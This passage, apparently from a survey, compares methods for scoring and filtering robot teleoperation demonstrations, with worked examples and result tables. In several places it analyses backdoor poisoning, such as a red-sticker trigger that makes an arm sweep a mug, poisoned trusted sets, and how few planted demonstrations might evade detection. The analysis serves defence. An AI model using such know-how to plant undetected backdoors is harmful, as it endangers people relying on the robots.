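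Suppose the trusted set has three steps: a reach, a grasp and a placement. A well-executed grasp in the training data has similarities of −0.3, 0.8 and −0.2 to these steps, and a fumbled grasp has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Both average 0.1, but the maximum is 0.8 for the good grasp and 0.1 for the fumbled one.

However, the maximum requires only one good match anywhere in the trusted set, so a step can score well because it resembles something the trusted operators did at another moment, even if it conflicts with what they did in the same situation.

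Averaging step scores over a demonstration reduces noise in a different way. If the errors in the step scores were independent, the average over 100 steps would have a tenth of the noise of a single score. Neighboring steps are correlated, so the real gain is smaller. Averaging also helps preserve coverage of the whole task. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps, they got many near-duplicate grasping moments and lost much of the reaching. However, a short fault in a long demonstration barely changes its average.

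To save computation, they skip the vision encoder and compress the gradients. This seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. On one real-robot task, curation accuracy was 83.6% using gradients from only the part of the VLA that outputs actions, compared with 82.1% using gradients from the whole model.

### What QoQ has been shown to separate

In simulation, Lee and colleagues used a RoboMimic dataset called Can-paired, which has 100 demonstrations that end with a soda can in the correct bin and 100 that fail. They used ten more successes as the trusted set. On a real Franka arm, they collected 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana, again with ten trusted successes, and trained GR00T N1, a VLA from NVIDIA. In both cases they set N to the number of successes in the data.

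They compared QoQ with two methods that keep the steps most similar to the trusted set and don't use the policy's gradients. Behavior Retrieval compares observations and actions, and Flow Retrieval compares the apparent motion between camera images. The table gives the share of retained steps that came from successful demonstrations.

| Method | Can (simulated) | Banana (real) |
|---|---|---|
| QoQ | 99.4% | 83.6% |
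| Behavior Retrieval | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Flow Retrieval | 56.9% | 57.7% |
| No curation | 55.4% | 58.7% |

The retrained policies also improved with QoQ, succeeding in 99.2% of simulated rollouts and 86.7% of real ones, compared with 76.0% and 56.7% for the better baseline in each setting. The real-robot figures are averages of only three runs, and the baseline's success rate varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 17.6 points).

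These tests are fairly easy because the bad demonstrations are outright failures, which anybody watching the recordings could label, and the curator knows how many there are. QoQ had further help on the Can data. Successful and failed operators reach for the can in the same way, so Lee and colleagues cut the reaching phase from QoQ's trusted set, leaving only grasping and moving. Choosing this cut requires knowing in advance where good and bad demonstrations differ. Lee and colleagues kept the reaching phase for the retrieval methods, which did poorly without it.

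They also tried messier data from DROID, a large collection recorded in many different places. From 133 successful and 67 failed demonstrations of moving a pen or pencil, QoQ retained a higher share of successes than either retrieval method. Random selection would give about 66.5% successes. They did not report how often a retrained policy succeeded for this test.

Another experiment used only successful demonstrations. The training data contained 20 demonstrations each of picking up a peach, a mango, a snack and gum, and the ten trusted demonstrations showed a banana. A policy trained on the half that QoQ ranked highest succeeded with the banana in 93.3% of trials, compared with 20% for Behavior Retrieval. So a good demonstration can also get a low QoQ score because it is less relevant to the trusted task.

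When no trusted set is available, rollouts can be used instead. Lee and colleagues had a policy attempt to open a cabinet 20 times, and it succeeded five times. They then scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. The policy trained on the curated demonstrations did better than the one trained on all of them. This variant is similar to CUPID and no longer saves robot time, because it requires rollouts.

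In ablations on the banana task, replacing the maximum with an average lowered both curation accuracy and policy success, and selecting steps instead of whole demonstrations lowered policy success. The choice of N also mattered, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several values.

### DataMIL: predicting the result of training on a subset

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, start from a different problem. A team has a handful of demonstrations of a new task and a huge pool of recordings from other tasks, robots and laboratories, and wants the part of the pool that will help. They use datamodels, which predict how well a policy would perform if it were trained on a given subset D of the pool. The prediction is a sum of one score τ per example:

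predicted performance of D = Σ τ(z), summed over the examples z in D

One way to find the scores is to train policies on many random subsets, measure each policy's performance, and fit the τ values by linear regression. Suppose there are three demonstrations, A, B and C. A policy trained on A and B scores 0.7, one trained on A and C scores 0.4, and one trained on B and C scores 0.3. The τ values that fit are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. Real performance isn't exactly additive, so the regression finds the closest additive approximation.

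This approach measures the effect of data by retraining, so it doesn't need a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. But it takes a lot of compute. For MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small policies, each on about a tenth of the data. This took 60 to 70 GPU-hours, and they could reuse the policies for all 50 tasks.

Training a large policy thousands of times is infeasible. Dass and colleagues instead differentiate through the training process to find how fast final performance changes with each example's weight. They do this only for the last 100 training steps and average the result over 20 or 30 rounds. A round is still three to five times slower than ordinary training, and scoring a pool of 300,000 demonstrations took three to four days on four A100 GPUs.

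In both versions, performance normally means the negative of the imitation loss on the trusted demonstrations. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that validation loss is often a noisy predictor of success, so they tested how much this matters for selecting data by also fitting datamodels to success rates measured in simulated rollouts. On four MetaWorld tasks, data chosen using the loss on trusted demonstrations gave only slightly lower success than data chosen using rollouts.

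This need not contradict Cowling's result, in which held-out error ranked policies in almost the reverse of their true order, because Cowling compared different kinds of policy, while a datamodel compares training sets for the same kind. Also, about three quarters of the steps in the MetaWorld pool came from a partly trained reinforcement-learning agent that succeeded only 21% of the time on average. A noisy measure can be good enough to reject data this bad but not to rank competent demonstrations.

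The benefit varied a lot between experiments. On ten tasks from LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, policies trained on data selected by DataMIL succeeded in 37.8% of rollouts on average, compared with 36.4% for Behavior Retrieval and 27.7% for the whole pool. The advantage over Behavior Retrieval is negligible. On real robots, one of which did not appear in the pool, average success across four settings was 61.0% with DataMIL, 40.0% with the best alternative and 30.9% with random selection. This gap is harder to dismiss than the one on LIBERO, although each setting had only 14 to 39 trials and a single training run.

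Dass and colleagues found that scoring 15-step segments worked better on LIBERO than scoring whole demonstrations. A segment still preserves a short piece of behavior, unlike the single steps selected in QoQ's ablation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. On the much larger real-world pool, they scored whole demonstrations instead, because training uses each example only a few times and its individual effect is hard to measure.

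The highest- and lowest-ranked recordings from the real-world pool usually looked alike, often showing the same robot or coming from the same dataset. The proposed explanation is that similar scenes can come with very different actions, some of which help the policy and some of which mislead it. A curator who only glances through the images would probably miss the difference.

### RoboDrop: comparing like with like

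*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) handles irrelevant comparisons differently from QoQ. It first finds the trusted steps that show a similar situation, then checks whether the gradients agree. This prevents a wrong action from scoring well merely because it would have been right at another point in the task.

The scoring takes place during a single pass of fine-tuning over the data:

1. When a candidate step comes up in training, restrict the trusted set to demonstrations with a similar instruction, and find the ten steps whose camera images are most similar to the candidate's.
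2. Average the gradients of these ten steps, giving more weight to closer images. An image similarity of 0.9 counts e times, or about 2.7 times, as much as one of 0.8.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the candidate's own gradient.
4. Average the similarities over each demonstration.
5. Discard the fine-tuned policy, remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest together with the trusted set.

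Because the steps come up in random order, each demonstration's score mixes comparisons from many stages of training. RoboDrop recomputes the trusted gradients every 200 updates to keep them current as the policy changes.

In an ablation on RoboMimic's Can task, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.88. This fell to 0.80 with the average gradient of the whole trusted set, to 0.82 without normalization, and to 0.84 when all the gradients came from one fixed version of the policy. Comparing images and actions without gradients gave 0.80.

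### Noise is easier to find than bad timing

Xu and colleagues tested RoboDrop on LIBERO by corrupting 10% of the demonstrations in one of two ways. They either added random noise to the actions or shifted the action sequence by two seconds relative to the camera images. The trusted set had two clean demonstrations per task. They also ran QoQ and DataMIL on the same data, with the following results for LIBERO's ten long tasks after removal of 10%:

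| Method | AUROC, noise | AUROC, time shift | Policy success, noise | Policy success, time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | – | – | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Behavior Retrieval | 0.91 | 0.82 | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| DataMIL | 1.00 | 0.69 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| QoQ | 1.00 | 0.62 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| RoboDrop | 0.99 | 0.96 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Removing exactly the corrupted 10% | – | – | 94.5% | 93.5% |

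QoQ and DataMIL separated the noisy demonstrations perfectly but did little better than guessing on the shifted ones, and their policies performed no better than those trained without curation. The movements in a shifted demonstration are smooth and competent, but they are paired with the wrong images. QoQ probably misses this because an action that comes two seconds late still resembles a trusted action from another moment, and DataMIL probably misses it because it scores everything against the trusted set as a whole. A backdoor demonstration can also show a competent movement in the wrong situation, so the time-shift column is likely more relevant to poisoning.

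### Differences between human operators

Gradient scores have a smaller advantage over simple rules on human data of varying quality. Xu and colleagues used four RoboMimic tasks, each with 100 demonstrations by proficient operators and 200 by weaker ones. RoboDrop averaged an AUROC of 0.88 at telling the two groups apart, compared with 0.84 for QoQ and 0.76 for DataMIL. Ranking the demonstrations by length, with longer ones treated as worse, also averaged 0.84.

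They report only rankings for this benchmark, and better rankings may not produce better policies. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested other scores, including CUPID, on mixed-skill RoboMimic data and found that no curated dataset significantly outperformed the full one. The measured benefit also depended on how they evaluated the policies. Keeping the shortest 75% of the Square demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% when they reported each policy's best checkpoint over 50 rollouts. With the final checkpoint and 200 rollouts, success was 80.5% for the full data and 79.5% for the curated data.

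The RoboDrop experiments also include real teleoperation errors. For each of four tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack or putting tape in a drawer, proficient operators recorded 80 demonstrations and non-experts recorded 20. The non-experts missed grasps, knocked things over and made unnecessary movements. Ten proficient demonstrations served as the trusted set. After curation, π₀.₅ had 20 rollouts per task:

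| Method | Average AUROC | Successes in 80 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | – | 28 |
| QoQ, 20% removed | 0.83 | 37 |
| DataMIL, 20% removed | 0.86 | 39 |
| Behavior Retrieval, 20% removed | 0.95 | 47 |
| RoboDrop, 20% removed | 0.98 | 51 |
| RoboDrop, automatic budget | 0.98 | 54 |

The improvement from 28 to 51 successes is too large to be chance, although the comparison doesn't include a policy trained after removing demonstrations at random. RoboDrop's lead over Behavior Retrieval is small enough to be luck. Behavior Retrieval did better here than QoQ, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. Each group tested its own method against competing methods on data it had collected itself, so the ranking of the older methods is still unsettled.

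### Letting the scores set the budget

A curator rarely knows how many demonstrations are bad. RoboDrop can estimate the removal budget from the distribution of its scores. It fits both a single bell curve and a mixture of two, then chooses between them using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of demonstrations, and L is the likelihood of the scores under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better. A single curve has two parameters (mean and variance), while a mixture of two curves with the same variance has four. With 90 demonstrations, the mixture therefore has the lower BIC only if it raises ln L by more than ln 90, or about 4.5.

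If RoboDrop selects the single curve, it keeps every demonstration. Otherwise, it removes each demonstration that belongs to the lower curve with a probability above 0.8. On the real-robot tasks, 20 of 90 candidates were by non-experts, and RoboDrop removed 17 to 21. On average, 94% of the demonstrations it removed were by non-experts, and it removed 90% of the non-expert demonstrations.

This works if the bad demonstrations form a visible cluster at the low end of the scores. Xu and colleagues got good results with non-expert shares from 10% to 40%, but did not test smaller shares. Three or four planted demonstrations among several hundred might not justify fitting a second curve, even if they had the lowest scores.

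### What the trusted set has to contain

QoQ, DataMIL and RoboDrop all assume that the trusted set is clean. Xu and colleagues call this reliance RoboDrop's remaining limitation, since experts may have to collect or check the reference demonstrations. They repeated the Can experiment with three different trusted sets and training seeds, and AUROC varied by only about 0.01. But all three sets were clean, and none of the experiments put a bad demonstration into the trusted set.

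The damage from a poisoned trusted demonstration would probably depend on how the method combines the trusted steps. If one of ten equally long trusted demonstrations is poisoned, it has a tenth of the weight in an average. QoQ takes the maximum instead, so that demonstration alone could give a high score to every candidate that repeats its behavior. RoboDrop has a similar weakness whenever the most similar images come from the poisoned demonstration, which is more likely if they contain a distinctive visual trigger.

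The trusted set also has to cover the behavior that matters. Xu and colleagues compared ATHENA with TAROT, a method that selects data to match a target set, and attributed TAROT's limited gains to its need for a precisely constructed target set. An unusual but valid strategy can score badly because no trusted operator used it. The opposite error, in which a harmful demonstration scores well, is more serious for detecting backdoors. If the trusted mug demonstrations all take place on a table without a red sticker, none of them shows what the arm should do when the sticker is present.

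## Quality scores based on predictability and on rollout outcomes

The CUPID experiments used two curation scores, DemInf and Demo-SCORE, as baselines. DemInf favors demonstrations whose actions are easy to predict, and Demo-SCORE drops those that resemble the policy's failures. Neither needs a trusted set or an estimate of how training on a demonstration changes the policy.

### Varied but predictable actions

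Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, built DemInf on the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. H(A) is the uncertainty about the robot's action when the state is unknown, and H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Mutual information is high when the dataset contains many different actions but the state largely determines the action.

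A low H(A|S) makes the data easier to imitate. If operators respond to the same scene in different ways, the policy has to learn all of them. An operator may also react to something the robot can't see, such as an object hidden from its cameras, and then the policy can't predict the response. Without the H(A) term, an arm that always made the same movement would look ideal, because its H(A|S) would be zero.

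### Two operators and two states

Suppose a mug is on the left or right of a table equally often, and two operators each move the arm left or right. The first operator always moves toward the mug. Half of the movements go each way, so H(A) is 1 bit, but the mug's position determines the direction, so H(A|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. The second operator moves at random. H(A) is again 1 bit, but knowing the mug's position doesn't help predict the direction, so H(A|S) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

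Curation needs a score for each demonstration within the pooled dataset. Mutual information is an average over all recorded steps, so each step has its own share:

log₂ [p(a|s) / p(a)]

This compares how common the action is in that state with how common it is overall. When we pool equal numbers of steps from the two operators, three quarters of the movements go toward the mug, and half of all movements go left. A step toward the mug contributes log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.58 bits, and a step away from it contributes log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. The consistent operator averages 0.58 bits and the random one −0.21, so a curator would discard the random operator's demonstrations first.

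However, the score measures agreement with the rest of the data, not whether the action was right. If the random operator were replaced by one who always moves away from the mug and supplies a quarter of the steps, the proportions would stay the same. Each of these steps would score −1, although the operator is perfectly consistent. If this operator supplied three quarters of the steps, the score would favor moving away from the mug. This probably helps explain why DemInf discarded the rarer but more reliable pick-up strategy in the TuckBox experiment.

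### Estimating the score from recordings

Counting works for two states, but no two camera images are identical. DemInf therefore trains two variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few numbers from which they can approximately reconstruct it. One compresses states and the other compresses actions or short sequences of actions. In the experiments with cameras, each state became 16 or 24 numbers. DemInf then estimates each step's share from its nearest neighbors:

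1. Find the distance ρ from the step to its k-th nearest neighbor, where the distance between two steps is the larger of their state distance and their action distance.
2. Count the other steps whose states lie within ρ (call this n_s) and the other steps whose actions do (n_a).
3. Give the step the score −ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm.
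4. Clip the most extreme 1% of scores at each end, then average the scores over each demonstration.

If similar states come with similar actions, the k-th neighbor is close and few other states lie within ρ. If the actions are scattered, the k-th neighbor in both state and action is farther away, so many more states lie within ρ. For example, if n_a is 40 in both cases, a step with 6 state neighbors scores −5.6 and a step with 60 scores −7.8.

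Hejna and colleagues advise against filtering individual steps. In good demonstrations of RoboMimic's Square task, the score was lowest around the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close. Filtering by step could therefore remove the grasps and keep the easy free motion. The opposite happened when QoQ selected single steps.

### DemInf's experiments

Hejna and colleagues compared quality scores on data with human quality ratings. For each score, they removed the lowest-ranked demonstrations and tracked the average human rating of the rest. On RoboMimic with camera images, DemInf beat every other score they tried, including VIP, which rates a demonstration by its apparent progress toward the goal, and a score based on disagreement among several policies. When the scores used exact object positions instead of images, VIP was almost as good as DemInf.

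They also recorded 80 demonstrations of loading a dish rack and 60 of putting a pen in a cup, half of them deliberately bad, with dropped objects, detours or jerky movements. DemInf ranked the dish-rack data as well as sorting by the labels did. But these faults were fairly easy to find, because the bad demonstrations took much longer, which helped VIP, and had erratic actions, which helped a score based partly on policy loss. A harder test used a two-armed robot picking up candy, with 40 to 100 demonstrations per task, about half of them by novices. DemInf was the most consistent method there, while the others often did little better than random selection.

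Filtering with DemInf also improved policies in simulation. Across 600 rollouts per dataset, it raised success by more than 10% on RoboMimic's Can task, and on Square, DemInf was the only score whose filtered data produced better policies than the full dataset. Agia and colleagues got the opposite result on Square, but they used diffusion policies, whereas Hejna and colleagues trained a simpler policy that predicts a single action. When demonstrations conflict, such a policy tends toward their average, which may match none of them, so it possibly benefits more from consistent data.

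Hejna and colleagues also trained real-robot policies on the higher-scoring half of the data for four tasks. These policies beat those trained on a random half in every task. On the pen task, though, training on all the data did slightly better than training on the higher-scoring half. They suggest that the policy needs more data to learn to interpret images in this harder task, even if some of the data is poor. With only 15 trials per policy, the difference could also be due to chance.

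### A long pause looks like good data

When the arm is still and the scene doesn't change, the next action is very easy to predict. Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf may therefore give high scores to demonstrations that make no progress. The H(A) term does little to prevent this, because it is computed over the whole dataset and one idle demonstration barely changes it.

A pause can even score higher than useful movement, although Cowling found that pauses can do real damage. Suppose the arm stands still in 5% of all steps, always in a state where it never does anything else. Each of these steps contributes log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits. If the remaining steps are split evenly between moving left and moving right, always toward the mug, each of those steps contributes log₂(1/0.475) = 1.1 bits.

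Hejna and colleagues recommend filtering out pauses and checking that every demonstration completes the task. DemInf can't check task completion itself, since an operator who misses the mug in the same way every time is also predictable. Following this advice would also catch a crude attack in which the arm freezes.

DemInf has two other limitations on larger datasets. It scores the data only once, even though removing a demonstration changes every other demonstration's neighbors. And if the dataset covers many tasks, ranking all demonstrations together could leave only the easiest tasks, because their actions are the most predictable.

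### Demo-SCORE: learning from the policy's failures

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from strategies that work for a person but not for a robot. An operator can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl and still put it in the rack, while a policy that copies this grip often drops it. Every demonstration succeeded, so the difference shows only when the policy tries each strategy. Demo-SCORE uses these attempts to filter the demonstrations:

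1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Run the policy from several checkpoints and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier on its rollouts. The input is the robot's own state at one step, such as its joint positions, and the target is the outcome of the whole rollout.
4. Test the classifiers on rollouts from the last checkpoint and keep the one with the lowest error.
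5. Average this classifier's predicted probability of success over the steps of each demonstration. Discard the demonstration if the average is no higher than a threshold, then retrain.

The threshold is the classifier's average prediction over the rollouts it was trained on, so the curator doesn't have to choose how many demonstrations to remove. Suppose half of the steps in those rollouts come from successes and half from failures, with average predictions of 0.8 and 0.3. The threshold is then 0.55, so the method keeps a demonstration that averages 0.7 and removes one that averages 0.4.

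Testing on a different checkpoint matters because a classifier can memorize chance outcomes in one set of rollouts, such as a good strategy that happened to fail. When Chen and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on rollouts from a single checkpoint, average success on one simulated task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

### Demo-SCORE's experiments

In simulation, Chen and colleagues mixed strategies in different proportions. For the square-peg task, they combined skilled human demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut differently. For a two-armed peg insertion task, they used three scripts, two of which sometimes blocked the overhead camera's view. They collected 100 rollouts from each of four checkpoints. The table gives the average success over all mixtures.

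| Training data | Square peg | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% | 58.3% |
| All, with more weight on those with low training loss | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| All, plus the policy's successful rollouts | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Demonstrations kept by Demo-SCORE | 94.4% | 90.8% |

These figures come from each policy's best checkpoint. Xu and colleagues showed in *CuraEval* that reporting results this way can produce misleading gains. But each evaluation had 256 rollouts, and gains of 14.5 and 32.5 points are probably too large to be an artifact of this choice. Weighting by training loss did not improve performance on the square-peg task, so the unreliable strategies there weren't simply the ones that were hard for the policy to fit.

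The filter sometimes removed a large share of the data. From 200 human and 100 scripted demonstrations, it removed 142, so at least 42 of those removed were human. With fewer rollouts (10 from each of the first three checkpoints and 50 from the last, 80 in total), average success on the square-peg task was still 92.0%.

On a real two-armed robot, Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, with 30 trials per policy. It tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker by the edge of its cap. A person reviewing the recordings could easily accept these choices.

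Demo-SCORE did less well on ordinary differences in skill. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on RoboMimic in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*. Their own method, which selects varied demonstrations without judging their quality, performed about as well as Demo-SCORE and worse than most of the other methods.

### Both outcomes have to occur

The classifier needs both successes and failures, whereas CUPID could rank the TuckBox demonstrations from failures alone.

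Giving rollouts credit for partial completion sometimes avoids this problem. In one task, a robot had to fetch a cup, fill it with jellybeans and deliver it. The policy trained on all 224 demonstrations never finished the task, so Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on the fraction of five subtasks that each rollout completed. The policy trained on the filtered demonstrations finished the whole task in 20% of trials, and the average share of subtasks completed rose from 27% to 49%.

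Demo-SCORE also depends on the rollouts covering the strategies in the data. If the policy never reproduces a strategy, the rollouts provide the classifier with no evidence of whether it works. Filtering can also narrow the range of situations the policy can handle, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for the final stage of training and not for pretraining.

### What each score can see

| | DemInf | Demo-SCORE |
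|---|---|---|
| Information used from a demonstration | States (including camera images) and actions | The robot's own state |
| Outcomes | None; assumes that every demonstration succeeded | Success or failure of each rollout |
| Trained policy | Not needed | Several checkpoints |
| Rollouts | None | 80 to 400 in simulation, 100 to 125 on the real robot |
| Additional models | Two autoencoders | Several small classifiers |
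| Removal budget | Chosen by the curator | Set by the threshold |

DemInf takes fewer resources to use on a physical robot, but it ranks demonstrations the same way whatever policy the curator plans to train. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticize scores computed separately from the policy for reflecting what a demonstration contains rather than how training on it changes the policy.

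In the backdoor example of the red sticker and the swept mug, the DemInf score may depend on whether the autoencoder preserves the sticker. If 16 numbers are too few to record such a small object, the encoded scene looks like any other mug scene, and the sweep stands out because the other operators acted differently. If the sticker is preserved, the sweep is a rare action that always occurs in its own distinctive state, and it could score as well as the pause in the example above.

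Demo-SCORE's classifier doesn't use camera images, so it can't detect the sticker. It could still detect the sweeping motion, but only if the policy had made a similar motion and failed during its rollouts. A successfully backdoored policy would not do that without the sticker.

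## Tests with faulty demonstrations planted in the data

Lee and colleagues used outright failures as the bad demonstrations in their main tests of QoQ. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) examines whether scores that detect one kind of fault also detect another, and whether removing the demonstrations they flag improves the policy.

### Wobbles and wrong actions

In a simple simulated task, an arm grasps an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller with access to the exact state of the scene supplies the clean demonstrations. The learned policy receives the arm's position, the gripper's state, the time, and an estimate of the object's position that is typically off by about 3 cm in each direction. It receives no camera images.

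Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations with either "subtle" or "structural" faults. The subtle faults were shaky actions, a fast tremor, a detour that loops back on itself, and an episode cut to about half its length. The structural fault was an early release, in which the gripper opens and drops the object partway to the goal.

The audit covered seven scores:

- *Smoothness* measures how smoothly the arm's speed changes.
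- *Entropy* is the spread (standard deviation) of the actions. More spread counts as better.
- *Length* is the length of the trajectory.
- *Isolation forest* summarizes each demonstration's actions in a few numbers, then splits the data at random values. A demonstration that ends up alone after few splits is an outlier and scores badly.
- *Ensemble* combines several of these action summaries.
- *Nearest neighbor* is the distance to the most similar demonstrations, using summaries of both states and actions.
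- *Trajectory alignment* measures how closely the states follow the dataset's overall pattern.

Of the seven methods, only nearest neighbor and trajectory alignment use the recorded states. None uses the policy's gradients, so the audit doesn't show how well CUPID, QoQ or RoboDrop would have done.

For each score, Bedi kept the top-ranked part of the data and trained a policy on 150 demonstrations drawn from it. Every policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, so differences between the policies come from the quality of the data. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with 50 rollouts per seed.

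| Score | AUROC, subtle faults | AUROC, early release | Policy success, subtle faults | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | – | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
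| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| No curation | – | – | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Perfect labels | – | – | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Isolation forest detected the subtle faults almost perfectly but was close to chance on the early release. Shaking and tremor change the statistics of the actions throughout a demonstration, whereas an early release mostly changes when the gripper opens. Bedi chose the faults partly to produce this contrast, so it isn't surprising that scores based only on actions missed the early release. The size of the gaps in policy success is more informative.

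An AUROC of 0.00 means that entropy separated the faulty demonstrations from the clean ones perfectly, but ranked them the wrong way round. Shaking and tremor increase the spread of the actions, which the entropy score counts as a sign of quality. Reversing the score would have made it the table's best detector of subtle faults, but its AUROC on the early release would have been only 0.53. Reversing the smoothness score would raise its AUROC on the early release to 0.76 and barely change it on the subtle faults. The right direction depends on the fault, which a curator doesn't know in advance.

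The early release is also easy to find without a score. The object never reaches the goal, so checking where it ended up would catch these demonstrations.

### Why detection did not ensure recovery

Nearest-neighbor curation raised success on the early-release data from 36.0% to 48.0%. Perfect labels would have raised it to 62.7%, so the method closed about 45% of the gap, although Bedi describes this as a third. Chance may account for much of the 12-point gain, which amounts to 72 successes in 150 rollouts instead of 54 and is the best result among seven scores. The two policies trained with perfect labels also differ by 9.3 points, although both learned from 150 clean demonstrations of the same task.

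Recovery is incomplete partly because even a good ranking leaves some faulty demonstrations in the data. Suppose that 40% of the demonstrations in a dataset are faulty, that the scores of clean and faulty demonstrations form two bell curves of equal width, and that the curator keeps the best-scoring 60% of the dataset. About 18% of the kept demonstrations are then faulty if the AUROC is 0.86, and about 25% if it is 0.76.

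How much damage the remaining faulty demonstrations do depends on the fault. Random shaking pushes the action in different directions, so it largely averages out over many demonstrations, but an early release repeats the same wrong action in the same part of the task, so more data doesn't average it out. Filtering by score can also remove clean demonstrations that were needed to train the policy.

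Trajectory alignment detected the early release but barely improved the policy. Bedi suggests that comparing each demonstration with the overall pattern of the dataset dilutes the signal, while nearest neighbor makes a more local comparison. But Bedi treats the two scores' AUROCs as comparable, when trajectory alignment's is 0.76 and nearest neighbor's is 0.86. Trajectory alignment's worse ranking could account for part of the difference between the policies.

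Smoothness was no better than guessing at finding subtle faults, yet the policy trained using it did nearly as well as the one trained with perfect labels. Some of these success rates varied by as much as 20 points between seeds, and Bedi treats them as only suggestive.

### When most of the data is faulty

The link between detection and success was even weaker in a more realistic simulator. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, planted the early release in a LIBERO task where the robot puts a bowl on a plate. The robot dropped the bowl in 64 of the 80 demonstrations, and the other 16 were clean. Curation with each score kept 60 of the 80.

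Most of the scores initially had an AUROC of 1.00, but they were mostly measuring length, because failed episodes ran to the 500-step limit and successful ones ended after about 325 steps. When Bedi cut every demonstration to 324 steps and scored them again, isolation forest fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and nearest neighbor to 0.71. Length may also have helped in other tests of curation scores, such as the dish-rack experiment for DemInf, in which the bad demonstrations took much longer.

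The table shows AUROC after this correction and the success of the retrained policies, averaged over three seeds with 30 rollouts each.

| Score | AUROC | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Entropy | 0.28 | 77.8% |
| Smoothness | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Gripper timing | 0.80 | 13.3% |
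| Isolation forest | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| No curation | – | 3.3% |
| Perfect labels | – | 93.3% |

Some of these scores have the same names as scores in the earlier audit but are calculated differently. Entropy now gives better scores to demonstrations with a small spread of actions, and isolation forest, nearest neighbor and trajectory alignment all compare demonstrations with a clean reference set. Gripper timing is a new score that records when the gripper first opens, so it targets exactly the fault that Bedi planted.

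Gripper timing had the highest AUROC but produced one of the worst policies. Bedi found that it kept faulty demonstrations in which the gripper released the bowl relatively late and discarded some borderline clean ones. This explains part of the result, but with only 16 clean demonstrations, a selection of 60 by any score in the table contains at least 44 faulty ones. Even the best possible selection is 73% faulty, compared with 80% for the full dataset, yet trajectory alignment raised success from 3.3% to 90.0%. Entropy ranked clean demonstrations as worse than faulty ones more often than not, and still raised success to 77.8%.

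Success in this experiment must therefore depend on more than the share of clean demonstrations. This may be because the policy, a small network, learns something like an average of the gripper commands in its data. A small change in the set of remaining faulty demonstrations could then tip the gripper from opening to staying closed. The results also vary widely between seeds (the standard deviation for nearest neighbor is 41.7 points), as expected near a tipping point. Bedi warns that the ranking of the scores may change at lower, more typical contamination rates.

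Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, scored each phase of a demonstration separately on three LIBERO tasks with the same early release and reported a negative result. Separate scores might be expected to help because the fault occurs in only one part of the task.

### Tracing a safety violation to the data

In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions with planted faulty demonstrations on simpler machines than robot arms. They used cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes under computer control, such as a drone or a building's heating. They start from a run in which the learned controller breaks a safety limit and look for the demonstrations responsible.

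All the scores use the general influence formula and differ only in the test quantity f. Standard influence sets f to the average prediction error over the test run, while IF-CPS uses three other choices. A high score always means that giving the demonstration more weight would make the outcome worse, so the curator removes the demonstrations with the highest scores, whereas CUPID removes those with the lowest.

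**Safety influence** measures how far the system goes past its limits. Write a limit as g(s) ≤ 0. If a room must stay below 26 °C, for example, g is the temperature minus 26. Then

f = Σ (1/β) ln(1 + exp(β g(s)))

where the sum runs over the steps of the test run and over all the limits, and β controls how sharp the transition is at the limit. With β = 5, a step at 27 °C contributes about 1, a step at 26 °C contributes 0.14, and a step at 24 °C contributes almost nothing. A plain count of violations would not work, because it doesn't change smoothly with the controller's parameters.

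Differentiating this f requires a model of how each action changes the next state. CUPID avoids needing one by averaging over rollouts, but a usable model often exists for a drone or a heating system.

**Trajectory influence** gives more weight to early mistakes, which have longer to compound. If ℓₜ is the prediction error at step t of the test run,

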